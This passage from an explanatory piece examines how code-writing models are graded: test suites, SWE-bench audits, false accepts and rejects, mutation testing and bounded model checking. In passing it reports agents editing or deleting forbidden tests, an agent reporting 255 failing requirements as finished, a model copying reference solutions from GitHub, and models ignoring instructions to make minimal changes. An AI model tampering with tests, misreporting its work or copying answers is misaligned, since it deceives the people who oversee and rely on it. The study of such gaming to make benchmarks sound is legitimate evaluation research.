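Chong and colleagues could run test suites for 157 of their code changes. Among the changes that compiled and could be tested, Qwen3-Coder passed 79% and Ministral 3 passed 72%. Over all 157, the order reverses, with Qwen3-Coder at 49% and Ministral 3 at 54%. The full count is still slightly unfair to Qwen3-Coder, because some of its missing answers were for files too large for the memory of the researchers' laptop.

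Refusals can distort a count of errors just as compile failures do. In Churilov's study, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per package mentioned (5.0%) but the lowest per answer (2.2%). It declined or returned no usable code for 32% of the prompts, which lowered its per-answer rate because an answer without code contains no invented packages.

Some experiments have to drop programs that do not compile. *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* (2026), for example, compares compiled Java files. When an experiment measures how often a model writes correct code, it is safest to keep every request in the denominator and publish the number of programs left after each step. But if the grader or its machine caused a failure, the experimenter should fix the cause and run the program again, or else remove that task for every model.

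## Grading by running tests, and wrong programs that pass

Once a program compiles, the grader can run hidden tests on it. Most published scores for code-writing models come from counting the programs that pass these tests.

### From patch to score

Suppose `largest`, the C function that returned 0 for a list of −3 and −1, is part of a bigger project, and a user reports the bug. A model reads the report and the project's code, then submits a patch.

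The grader starts a fresh container for each patch, so files left by one attempt cannot affect the next. The container is an isolated environment that holds the project as it was before the repair, along with fixed versions of the libraries it needs.

The grader then applies the patch, which lists the lines to remove and add, with a few unchanged lines around them to mark the place. If those unchanged lines do not match the file, the patch does not apply and the attempt scores 0.

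Next, the grader copies the hidden tests into the project and overwrites any test files of the same name. Otherwise, an agent could pass by editing or deleting a test that its patch would fail. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) is a benchmark that places coding agents in a simulated software company. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), 94 of the benchmark's assignments explicitly forbade changes to existing tests, and agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of those 94 anyway.

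The grader runs the tests under a time limit and saves everything they print. A parser then searches this log for the name and result of each test. Test tools print results in different formats, so the parser has to match the project's test tool. A test that is missing from the log should count as failed. Otherwise, a patch that crashes the test run halfway through would not be graded on the remaining tests.

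The last step turns the results into a score. SWE-bench, the family of bug-fixing tasks that includes SWE-bench Verified, uses two lists of tests for each task. SWE-bench made these lists by running the project's tests on the old code and again with the reference solution applied. Tests that failed before the fix and passed after it are "fail-to-pass", and tests that passed both times are "pass-to-pass". A patch solves the task only if it passes every test on both lists.

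For `largest`, a test that expects `-1` from `[-3, -1]` is fail-to-pass, and a test that expects `3` from `[3, 1, 2]` is pass-to-pass. An empty patch fails the first test and passes the second. A patch that makes the function return `-1` for every list passes the first and fails the second. A patch that starts `best` at the first number in the list passes both.

### All of the tests or a share of them

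SWE-bench gives each attempt a 1 or a 0. Reporting the share of tests passed instead can make the same attempt look far better.

In SWE-CoWork, an agent receives a short handoff note, collects the requirements from 26 simulated colleagues, and changes a real open-source project. The reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines on average. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed only 8 of the 101 assignments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. Stripe found a similar gap when it tested agents on payment software. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports an average score of 78.1% in Stripe's tests, but only 29.4% of the runs passed every required check.

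Some gap between the share of tests passed and the share of assignments completed is unavoidable in long tasks. If an assignment had five independent parts and an agent had a 63% chance of getting each one right, it would complete the whole assignment only about 10% of the time. But SWE-CoWork has evidence that the parts are not independent. When GPT-6 Astra received all the requirements at the start, its share of passed tests rose to almost 79%. With five independent parts, that should have tripled the number of completed assignments, yet the number did not change, because the additional passes came in assignments that still failed other tests.

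The agents' own reports could not replace tests. Cornelißen writes that Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them failed their tests.

The all-or-nothing rule suits an experimenter who wants to know whether a project could use the code as it is. The share of tests passed is more informative for weak models or very long tasks, where nearly every attempt would otherwise score 0. But it gives a feature with ten tests ten times the weight of a feature with one. Including pass-to-pass tests can also inflate it. If a task has 2 fail-to-pass tests and 198 pass-to-pass tests, an empty patch scores 99%. A sensible version computes the share over the fail-to-pass tests alone and gives 0 to any patch that breaks a pass-to-pass test.

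A grader can also give credit for each repaired bug instead of each passed test. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) does this by planting up to four bugs in a correct program. To judge the model's repair of one bug, the grader fixes all the others with the reference solution and runs the tests. The model's recall is the share of bugs it repaired. The benchmark also measures precision, roughly the share of the model's changed lines that were necessary for the repairs.

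Models with similar test pass rates can differ widely in precision. GPT-5.1-Codex passed all the tests on 76.1% of the tasks with a precision of 39.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed them on 75.7% with a precision of 71.8%. GPT-5.1-Codex often rewrote much of the program, even though the instructions asked for minimal changes. GPT-5.5, a newer model, passed the tests on 84.3% of a separate set of longer bugs with a precision of 60.9%.

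### Several attempts at the same task

Experimenters usually sample several programs per task and often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes the tests. If the model wrote n programs and c of them passed, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked from the n all failed.

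Suppose the model wrote ten programs and three passed. For k = 1, the estimate is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five programs from ten, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. The experimenter repeats this for every task and averages the results.

A simpler calculation treats 30% as the model's exact success rate and gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832 for k = 5. This method gives results that are too low on average, because ten programs measure the success rate only roughly. The formula with C is correct on average if the samples are independent, but it needs at least k programs per task.

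A pass@5 of 0.917 is much higher than a pass@1 of 0.30, but it applies to a user who asks five times and can recognise a program that works. Both figures count every program that passes as correct. If one of the three passing programs is a false accept, the true figures are 0.20 for one attempt and 0.778 for five.

### How a wrong program passes

A model could try to repair `largest` by starting `best` at −1,000 instead of 0. The new function returns −1 for `[-3, -1]` and 3 for `[3, 1, 2]`, so it passes both tests. It is still wrong, because it returns −1,000 for `[-2000, -1500]` instead of −1,500.

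EvalPlus (Liu et al., 2023) drew attention to this problem by giving the short Python tasks in HumanEval 80 times as many tests. A language model proposed inputs, a program varied them, and a reference solution supplied the expected outputs. Some programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. The models tested are now out of date, but later benchmarks had the same weakness.

SWE-bench takes its tests from the changes that programmers made to real projects. Programmers write such tests to confirm that their own changes work, and have no reason to think about all the wrong ways somebody else might attempt them. UTBoost, a 2025 tool, used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench and exposed 345 wrong patches that the original tests had missed.

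Some of the same researchers then built SWE-ABS, which Yu and colleagues used to re-grade 11,041 passing patches. In one of their examples, the task was to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, so the reference solution converts the password to text first. The original test tried only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and passed, although they would fail if somebody set the password to a number.

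### Finding the missing tests

SWE-ABS uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in two stages. The first stage looks for code that no test runs. GPT-5 receives the bug report, the reference solution and the original tests, and writes more tests. It then looks for new tests that depend on details of the reference solution, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them. A separate program traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed code or depend on it. If the tests miss any of these lines, GPT-5 writes new ones that reach them.

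Measuring coverage, meaning which lines the tests run, would not help catch the bad repair of `largest`, since the list 3, 1, 2 already runs every line of the function. A test can run a faulty line and still pass, because the fault may not affect the result for that input.

The second stage of SWE-ABS therefore uses mutation testing, a technique from the 1970s for testing the tests. The tester makes a small change to a correct program and runs the tests on the changed version, called a mutant. If no test fails, the tests have missed a fault. In the correct `largest`, for example, changing `i < length` to `i < length - 1` makes the loop skip the last number. A test on the list 3, 1, 2 still passes because the largest number comes first, but a test on the list −3, −1 fails.

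Some mutants behave the same as the original program. If `list[i] > best` becomes `list[i] >= best`, the function replaces the largest number so far with an equal one and returns the same result. No test can detect such an equivalent mutant, and no general method can recognise all of them.

Traditional tools make mutants by fixed rules, such as replacing a plus with a minus. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* compared the default rules of two popular tools with a list of 23 kinds of bug and found that the rules covered only 10. A fixed rule is unlikely to change "start at the first number" to "start at −1,000", a mistake that a hurried programmer might well make.

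SWE-ABS uses a language model to write mutants of the reference solution that pass the original tests but contain a subtle, plausible mistake. Three language models then vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the bug report and whether it is equivalent to the reference. If a faulty mutant passes the tests, GPT-5 writes a new test to reject it. If an equivalent mutant fails, the tests are too strict, and GPT-5 loosens them.

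### What the stronger tests changed

The 11,041 patches came from the 30 agents that scored highest on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The 2,184 that failed the new tests, 19.78% of the total, were spread over 251 of the 500 tasks. The average agent lost 14.56 percentage points. These are the results for the five agents that had led the ranking:

| Agent | Original tests | With UTBoost | With SWE-ABS | New rank |
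|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 77.8% | 62.2% | 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.8% | 65.4% | 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 75.6% | 61.2% | 8 |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 76.2% | 63.8% | 3 |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 75.8% | 61.8% | 6 |

All 30 agents changed rank, and the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.82. The top five had been only 2.4 points apart but lost between 12.0 and 16.6 points each, so differences in how often they benefited from weak tests were enough to reorder them. An experimenter can still use the original tests to distinguish a strong agent from a very weak one, but not to choose among the leaders.

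Yu and colleagues also measured what each stage contributed. GPT-5's initial tests rejected at least one patch on 190 tasks. Adding tests for uncovered code raised this to 198, and adding mutants raised it to 251. The average loss per agent rose from 10.34 to 11.30 to 14.56 points. Mutants added much more than coverage, but neither added as much as asking a strong model to write more tests when it could see the reference solution. The comparison slightly understates the value of coverage, because the initial tests had probably already reached most of the relevant lines.

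Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. On SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark that covers several programming languages, the best agent scored 45.89%. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of its tasks, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.46 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

### Was a fifth of the patches really wrong?

Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 strengthened suites by hand and found that 53 rejected valid fixes because they required behaviour specific to the reference solution. The researchers corrected the 53 suites before counting the 2,184 rejections.

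When they excluded the 53 suites, the number of rejected patches fell to 1,683, about 15% of the total, and the rank correlation rose to 0.86. The difference of 501 patches comes from 45 corrected suites, about 11 patches per suite, compared with 8 in the others. These tasks may have had weaker tests to begin with, or the corrected suites may still be a little too strict.

Whether the 25 Django patches are wrong is debatable, because it depends on whether Django should accept a number as a password. The request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not cover this. A cautious maintainer would want the conversion, but a model that left it out still did what was requested.

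Other evidence supports the stronger tests. Two of the researchers examined 100 rejected patches and found an error in each. The logic was wrong in 47, and 35 handled the main case but missed others. They were judging their own tests, though, and an outside reviewer might have been more lenient. In a check on 50 tasks, GLM-4.7 wrote the tests instead of GPT-5. Both sets of tests rejected patches on 31 tasks, but the average loss was 15.93 points with GLM-4.7 and 19.40 with GPT-5.

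The estimate also depends heavily on the method used to find faults. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, less than 1%. This doesn't show that the rest were correct, since a better search might find faults in them. For SWE-bench Verified, 15% is the safer figure to quote, because it doesn't rely on the corrected suites.

### A benchmark whose tests held up

False accepts were much rarer in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*. Some of its tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. The researchers took 216 model-written repairs, 24 from each of nine models, that had passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the reference solution. They submitted these to the official judge of LeetCode, a programming problem website, which runs its own full set of hidden tests. The judge rejected 4 of them (1.85%). Given the sample size, the true rate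 could plausibly be between 0.7% and 4.7%. Experienced Python programmers also read 100 repairs that had passed their tests and found no errors.

This is consistent with the results from SWE-bench, because the contest tests had a different purpose. Contest organisers expect thousands of wrong answers and write tests to catch them. They also specify the inputs and outputs exactly, whereas a bug report often leaves the reader to guess what should happen in unusual cases.

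The models also had an easier job because each one started from a program that was correct except for a few planted bugs. A small edit was usually enough and left little room for new mistakes. The four rejected repairs had an average precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the accepted ones, which means that models had rewritten more of the program when the repair failed. Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, but LiveCodeBench's tests seem less reliable when models write whole programs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* cites a false accept rate of 6.5% for that use.

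The second check also differed, since LeetCode's judge runs a fixed set of tests while SWE-ABS keeps looking for wrong patches that pass and writes tests to catch them. A similar search would probably find a few more faults among the 212 accepted repairs.

An experimenter should therefore not apply one benchmark's false accept rate to another benchmark, or even to a different kind of task with the same tests.

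### Catching most wrong programs or all of them

Two common metrics measure a test suite against a collection of known wrong programs. The detection rate is the share of wrong programs that the tests reject. Verifier accuracy is the share of tasks on which the tests reject every wrong program.

Detection rate and verifier accuracy can differ widely. SAGA, a method by Ma and colleagues, combines human expertise with a language model to write tests. Its tests caught 90.62% of wrong programs (detection rate), but they caught every wrong program on only 32.58% of tasks (verifier accuracy).

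Suppose there are ten tasks with ten wrong programs each, and the tests miss ten programs in total. The detection rate is 90% however the missed programs are spread across tasks. Verifier accuracy is also 90% if they all belong to one task, but zero if each task has one.

Verifier accuracy also depends on the number of wrong programs in the collection, because adding more can lower it but never raise it. If each wrong program had an independent 9.38% chance of getting past SAGA's tests, eleven per task would bring verifier accuracy down to about a third. Two test suites can therefore be compared on this measure only if both were run on the same programs.

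For a survey that samples one program per task, the detection rate matters more than verifier accuracy, because it determines how many wrong programs are counted as correct. Verifier accuracy matters more when a model has many attempts at each task, because a single gap in the tests may be enough for a wrong program to pass.

### Many samples make weak tests weaker

Suppose a wrong program has a 5% chance of passing the tests. If a model writes ten wrong programs for a task, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty, it is about 64%. An experimenter who keeps generating programs until one passes will often accept a wrong program on a task that the model cannot do.

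The effect is worst on hard tasks. With the same 5% chance that a wrong program passes, about one passing program in ten is wrong on a task the model solves 30% of the time. On a task it solves 2% of the time, about seven in ten are wrong, because wrong programs far outnumber right ones. Adding difficult tasks to a benchmark can therefore make its passes less trustworthy, even if the tests are as good as before.

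The 40% figure assumes that every wrong program has the same independent 5% chance of passing, whatever the task. In practice, some tasks have weaker tests than others. If the tests for one task in twenty accepted every wrong program and the tests for the rest accepted none, the average chance would still be 5%, but ten wrong programs for a task would be no more likely to produce a false accept than one. Real benchmarks fall between these two extremes, so the chance that at least one of ten wrong programs passes is between 5% and 40%.

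Both figures also assume that the model samples without feedback from the tests. An agent that sees the verdict can revise its program towards whatever the tests accept, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for doing so. The chance of a false accept may then be much higher than either figure.

One remedy is to choose a program with one test suite and score it with another. If an experimenter picks the one program out of ten that passes a suite and then scores it with the same suite, it is certain to pass. A second suite can still reject it, but it should contain different kinds of inputs, since a program with a bug that neither suite's inputs expose will pass both.

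## Correct programs that fail the tests

Tests can also reject a correct program. Suppose the programmer who originally repaired `largest` moved the comparison into a new function, `larger_of`, and wrote a test that calls it. A model that only changes the starting value of `best` has repaired the reported bug, but its version has no `larger_of`. The test file does not build, so none of its tests run and the correct repair scores 0.

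The bug report never mentioned `larger_of`. Tests taken from real projects often depend on such details because whoever wrote the test had just written the fix and knew its names, file paths and messages. The report usually came earlier, from someone who didn't know them.

### Two tasks that reject valid repairs

Pylint, a program that checks Python code, includes a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that give a value's intended type, and asked for "something like" `a : String` in the diagram. This report became the SWE-bench Verified task pylint-4551. The project's own fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which the hidden test file imports before its first test. If a submission lacks that function, the file stops with an import error and every test in it counts as failed.

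OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out that a correct solution does not need a function with the name used in the tests. A model could read the type hints inside an existing function, draw a correct diagram and still score 0, because to pass it has to guess the name and put the function in the right file.

In sympy-18199, the hidden tests require whole features that the task doesn't mention. SymPy is a Python library for algebra, and its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user noticed that `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` missed the root x = 0, which is a solution because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17. A short check for this case fixes the bug.

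The change that fixed the missing root also addressed two other reports about the same function and made it work when p is not a prime number. The tests cover all three reports, but the task description contains only the one about the missing root. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two reports.

### Screening tasks by reading them

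Both tasks had already been carefully screened. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI removed the task if any of them reported a serious problem. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn asked why a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers had chosen in a discussion the model never sees.

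The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other problems and chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The remaining tasks were easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening had removed many impossible tasks.

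OpenAI expected this rule to remove some good tasks, yet it did not remove pylint-4551 or sympy-18199. None of the three developers assigned to either task can therefore have reported a serious problem. Reviewers can easily miss that a test is too strict, because the original fix passes it and they have to imagine other correct solutions that would fail.

### OpenAI's two audits

In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The reviewers judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) to have flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 49 tasks (35.5%) the tests required details of the original fix, as in pylint-4551. In 26 (18.8%) the tests checked functionality that the task description did not mention,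 as in sympy-18199. The remaining 7 (5.1%) had other flaws.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but five months later it audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then had the 286 reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents with access to the project's code ran tests and investigated failed attempts several times per task, and a researcher then made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 to be broken.

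| Audit | Judged broken | Share of the tasks reviewed | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, engineers | 82 | 59.4% of 138 | 16.4% of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro, AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 69.9% of 286 | 27.4% of 731 |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 249 | 87.1% of 286 | 34.1% of 731 |

The two reviews of SWE-bench Pro assigned overlapping types of flaw in 74% of cases. This figure measures how often they agreed about what was wrong with a task, not how often they reached the same verdict. The reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view.

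The second audit also counts a task as broken if its tests are too weak, which causes false accepts. The engineers chose this as the main flaw for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. Without those tasks, the engineers' total falls to about 25% and the agents' to about 23%, so the two reviews nearly agree on how many tasks have overly strict tests or an incomplete or misleading description.

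### What an audit of selected tasks supports

OpenAI found flaws in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited. It chose tasks that a model had repeatedly failed, which are more likely to have tests that reject valid solutions, so this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, and the share is higher if any of the 362 unaudited tasks are flawed.

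The 362 problems probably include a few with overly strict tests, because a strict test goes unnoticed if o3 happens to choose the same names as the original programmer, or remembers them. So 16.4% is best read as a minimum, provided the engineers were right about the 82 problems.

The same caution applies to SWE-bench Pro, because OpenAI's reviewers did not look closely at the 445 tasks that the filter passed. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) later reviewed all 731 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and repaired or removed 480 of them, in some cases because of faults in the grading software. In 141 tasks (19% of the 731), the main defect was that the tests required something the instructions never stated, and in another 15 the instructions contradicted the tests.

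Dan and colleagues repaired 119 of the 141 by editing the instructions. Only 25 of those repairs came from tasks that their two automated audits had flagged, and the other 94 came from a final pass over the whole set. Many of the 94 probably fixed mild problems, since most repairs were short additions such as an exact value, and a careful programmer could have worked out some of these from the surrounding code.

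Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published its findings from both audits but not the labels for individual tasks. Outsiders therefore cannot check the judgements or recompute a model's score excluding the broken tasks.

### Why maintainers found so few

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The patches covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task (3.7%).

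With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 19%. The two studies also measured different things, since OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test could reject a valid solution, while the maintainers asked whether it had rejected one, which can only happen if the model wrote a valid solution.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, 80 of which have tests that reject every valid solution except the original one. A weak model that writes valid solutions for half of all tasks fails 210 of the sound tasks and all 80 flawed ones. Its solutions to 40 of the flawed tasks are valid, so 40 of its 290 failures (14%) are false rejects. A strong model that writes valid solutions for 95% of the tasks fails only 21 sound tasks and the same 80 flawed ones, so 76 of its 101 failures (75%) are false rejects.

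As models improve on the same benchmark, their real failures disappear and the failures caused by flawed tasks remain. METR's patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the oldest of which failed many tasks that newer models solve. The maintainers who reviewed the patches covered only three projects and had strict standards, so they might have rejected a working patch for its style. METR's result is reassuring about older models' scores on those projects, but it does not justify treating a current model's few remaining failures as real.

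### Finding unstated names automatically

Engineers are expensive, but a program can do part of the search for tests that depend on details the task neither states nor implies. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, calls this problem a "specification-oracle gap" and built a static audit for it, which reads the tests without running them. For code in five languages, the audit lists every name, path and fixed value that a scored test depends on and classifies each one to find such details.

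On held-out examples, about one in nine of the audit's alarms was false (89.2% precision), and it missed about one in fourteen real cases (92.9% recall). It looks for names, paths and values, so its scope is narrower than that of OpenAI's reviews. It could overlook a missing feature such as the one in sympy-18199, because such a feature need not involve a new name.

Ding applied the audit to SWE-Milestone, a coding benchmark with 98 graded milestones and 35 published agent runs. In 25 milestones, at least one test depended on a name or path that an agent could not have inferred. Build units (groups of code that compile together) whose tests had such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for comparable units without one.

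The 32-point gap is large, but the affected units might also have been harder in ways the comparison missed. To avoid this problem, Ding ran a second experiment that took reference solutions, which pass by definition, and withheld one hidden name at a time. In 126 of 128 cases, the unit's tests no longer compiled.

The leaderboard's ranking stayed largely the same when Ding removed the affected tests, although scores shifted within individual projects. This is probably because a missing name stops most agents equally. Weak tests affect agents less evenly, and when Yu and colleagues strengthened those of SWE-bench Verified, all 30 agents changed rank. Some overly strict tests may be acceptable in an experiment that only compares two models, but not in one that reports how often a model succeeds, because they can lower the score by many points.

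How researchers build a benchmark seems to matter most. In four other benchmarks, Ding found gaps in a third or more of the tasks whose descriptions came from release notes or from summaries written by a language model, but almost none in tasks that people had screened or had written for their tests. The effect on scores also depends on the grading rule. One missing name fails the whole task under all-or-nothing grading, but it lowers the score only partly if the grader counts passing tests.

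### Why memorised solutions help

The affected units in SWE-Milestone still passed in about a fifth of the runs. Some of these passes may be due to errors in the audit, but Ding also found that the gaps favour agents that reproduce names from the original project. An agent can do this if its model saw the project's later code during training.

OpenAI found that its own model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that engineers had considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

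To test how common such memorization was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns about each task in SWE-bench Verified. All three models reproduced the original fix or the task's wording for at least some tasks. Given only one task's identifier, Gemini produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

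Memorised solutions can raise scores on any test, but a model can hardly pass a flawed test without them. In the invented benchmark, the strong model scores 399 out of 500, or 79.8%, because it passes 95% of the 420 sound tasks and none of the 80 flawed ones. Suppose a second model is equally good at programming but has memorised the unstated names for 40 of the flawed tasks. It passes 95% of those as well, which adds 38 tasks and raises its score to 87.4%, a lead of 7.6 points that comes entirely from memorisation.

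This could make a leaderboard's order less stable than Ding's result suggests, if some models have memorised much more than others. It also means that a high score does not show that a benchmark is free of overly strict tests. Frontier models reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, but if a quarter of its tasks had rejected every solution that did not come from memory or a lucky guess, a model relying on neither could have scored at most 75%.

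An agent with internet access can look up the original fix. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Blocking the network does not stop a model from reproducing fixes it saw in training.

### Stating what the tests require

The usual fix is to add the missing requirement to the task. Graders still need hidden tests, and *Relic* (2026), a study of cooperating agents, allows them to hide test cases but not requirements. In its example, a task asks for a program that reads JSON and CSV. A hidden test may use a JSON file that the model has never seen, but not a YAML file, because the task never asked for YAML support.

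*TestJack* (2026) also accepts unstated requirements that follow from the task together with the project's documented behaviour. If every function in a project returns an error for an empty list, a test can fairly expect a new function to do the same. *SWE-sweep* (2026) applies a similar standard to error messages, and allows a test to check their exact wording only if it is part of what the project promises its users. Four reviewers assessed 50 of its bugs. For each bug, a majority considered the tests fair, and the reviewers were unanimous on 47.

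Dan and colleagues required the instructions to state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, without saying how the reference solution implements it. One of their tasks involved listing the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents followed the instructions and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. No agent solved the task until the instructions said to remove the extension. After that change, all five systems they tested solved it.

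The rule would also fix pylint-4551, either by naming `get_annotation` in the task or by testing the finished diagram. Testing the diagram is better, because users see the diagram and do not care which function produced it. The task should name a function when other code will call it directly. Dan and colleagues discarded 22 tasks with unstated requirements. They discarded some of these because the tests checked how the original programmer wrote the code, and stating that in the task would have given the solution away.

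Instructions can specify too much. One set in SWE-bench Pro told the agent to change a particular block of code around a particular function call. Dan and colleagues replaced this with a description of the error that users of the code should receive.

Users also rarely write complete instructions. *RealSWE* (Lee, 2026) found that 88% of real requests to coding agents contained a problem statement and at most a little context, compared with 7% of benchmark tasks. When Lee rewrote benchmark tasks in this style, the success rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 points. Strict tests may cause some of that fall, because a short request allows more valid solutions that the tests reject.

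Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* keeps the requests short and changes the tests instead. An AI agent follows expert-designed recipes to write behavioural tests that fit each submitted solution, whatever names the solution uses. This avoids the pylint problem, but two solutions to the same task may face different tests, and the testing agent's mistakes are a new source of wrong verdicts.

### Trying solutions that somebody else wrote

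The most direct way to find an overly strict test is to run it on correct solutions by programmers who did not know the original fix. Dan and colleagues did this for every instruction they repaired after an audit flag. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the edited instructions, and the edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The whole review took 23 engineers 404 hours.

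Reviewing the text alone takes less work but is a weaker check. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had three language models judge whether each of 4,404 task descriptions contained everything a competent engineer would need, and kept only the descriptions that all three accepted. Both the models and the description writers could see the hidden tests. For 575 of the descriptions, no model had ever solved the task without seeing the tests, so the only evidence that those tasks are fair is the reviewers' judgement.

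*E2E-SWE* (2026) reduces this problem by splitting up the review. One AI reviewer checks the tests against the reference solution without reading the task, and another checks the task against the tests without seeing the solution. Coding agents then attempt the task, and reviewers examine the tests that the agents fail. These attempts can expose flaws that reviewers miss by reading alone. Dan and colleagues also used agents' failures this way and flagged 39 tasks that had passed an audit of the text.

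One successful solution does not prove that a test is fair. If a test rejects 20% of valid solutions, a single valid solution has an 80% chance of passing and leaving the flaw undetected. With ten independent valid solutions, the chance that all pass is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. When a solution fails, a person must decide whether the program or the test is wrong, which is easy if several solutions fail on the same missing name.

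Language models can easily write trial solutions, but a model that has memorized the original fix will use the original names and pass an unfair test. For tasks from public projects, at least some of the trial solutions should come from programmers who have never seen the fix.

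## Grading with model checkers and program verifiers

Even a fair test checks only one input at a time. The sum program passed for small numbers and failed only for a pair that ESBMC found. Model checkers and program verifiers can cover all inputs at once, but someone must state the property formally, and each verdict holds only within limits that a grader can easily drop when it turns the verdict into a score.

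### Unrolling a loop and asking a solver

This C fragment sets aside room for three numbers and writes four:

```c
int a[3];
for (int i = 0; i < 4; i++)
    a[i] = 0;
```

The property to check is that every write lands inside the array. ESBMC builds a formula for the solver by bounded model checking, which examines all runs of a program up to a length k. This method unrolls the program k times and negates the property before calling the solver (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026, *ESBMC*).

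Unrolling replaces the loop with k copies of its body, each with its own version of the counter. For k = 3, the copies give

i₁ = 0, i₂ = i₁ + 1, i₃ = i₂ + 1

The checker then adds the opposite of the property, that at least one write misses the array:

i₁ ≥ 3 or i₂ ≥ 3 or i₃ ≥ 3

The solver searches for values that make all of this true. The counters can only be 0, 1 and 2, so it finds none, and the checker reports no violation. For k = 4, the formula gains i₄ = i₃ + 1 and the alternative i₄ ≥ 3. The values 0, 1, 2 and 3 now make it true. They are a counterexample because the loop's fourth pass writes to `a[3]`, which doesn't exist.

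Tihanyi and colleagues give the general formula:

BMC(k) = I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ))

The states s₁ to sₖ each consist of the program's position and the values of all its variables. I is true of a state if the program can start in it, T is true of two states if the program can step from the first to the second, and φ is true of a state if it satisfies the property. The formula has a solution exactly when some run of at most k states breaks the property.

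The fragment takes no input, so running it once with memory checks on would also reveal the bug. The solver becomes useful when the loop runs `n` times and the user types `n`. It then has to find a value for `n` as well, and at k = 4 it returns a value of 4 or more.

The clean result at k = 3 is correct but misleading, because the loop hadn't finished. A checker can guard against this by also testing whether any iterations remain after the last copy. Here one remains, so the checker reports that k is too small instead of passing the fragment. If the array had room for four numbers, the fragment would pass at k = 4 with no iterations left over, which would be a proof because no run could be longer.

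Some loops have no practical limit:

```c
for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; i++)
    a[i % 3] = 0;
```

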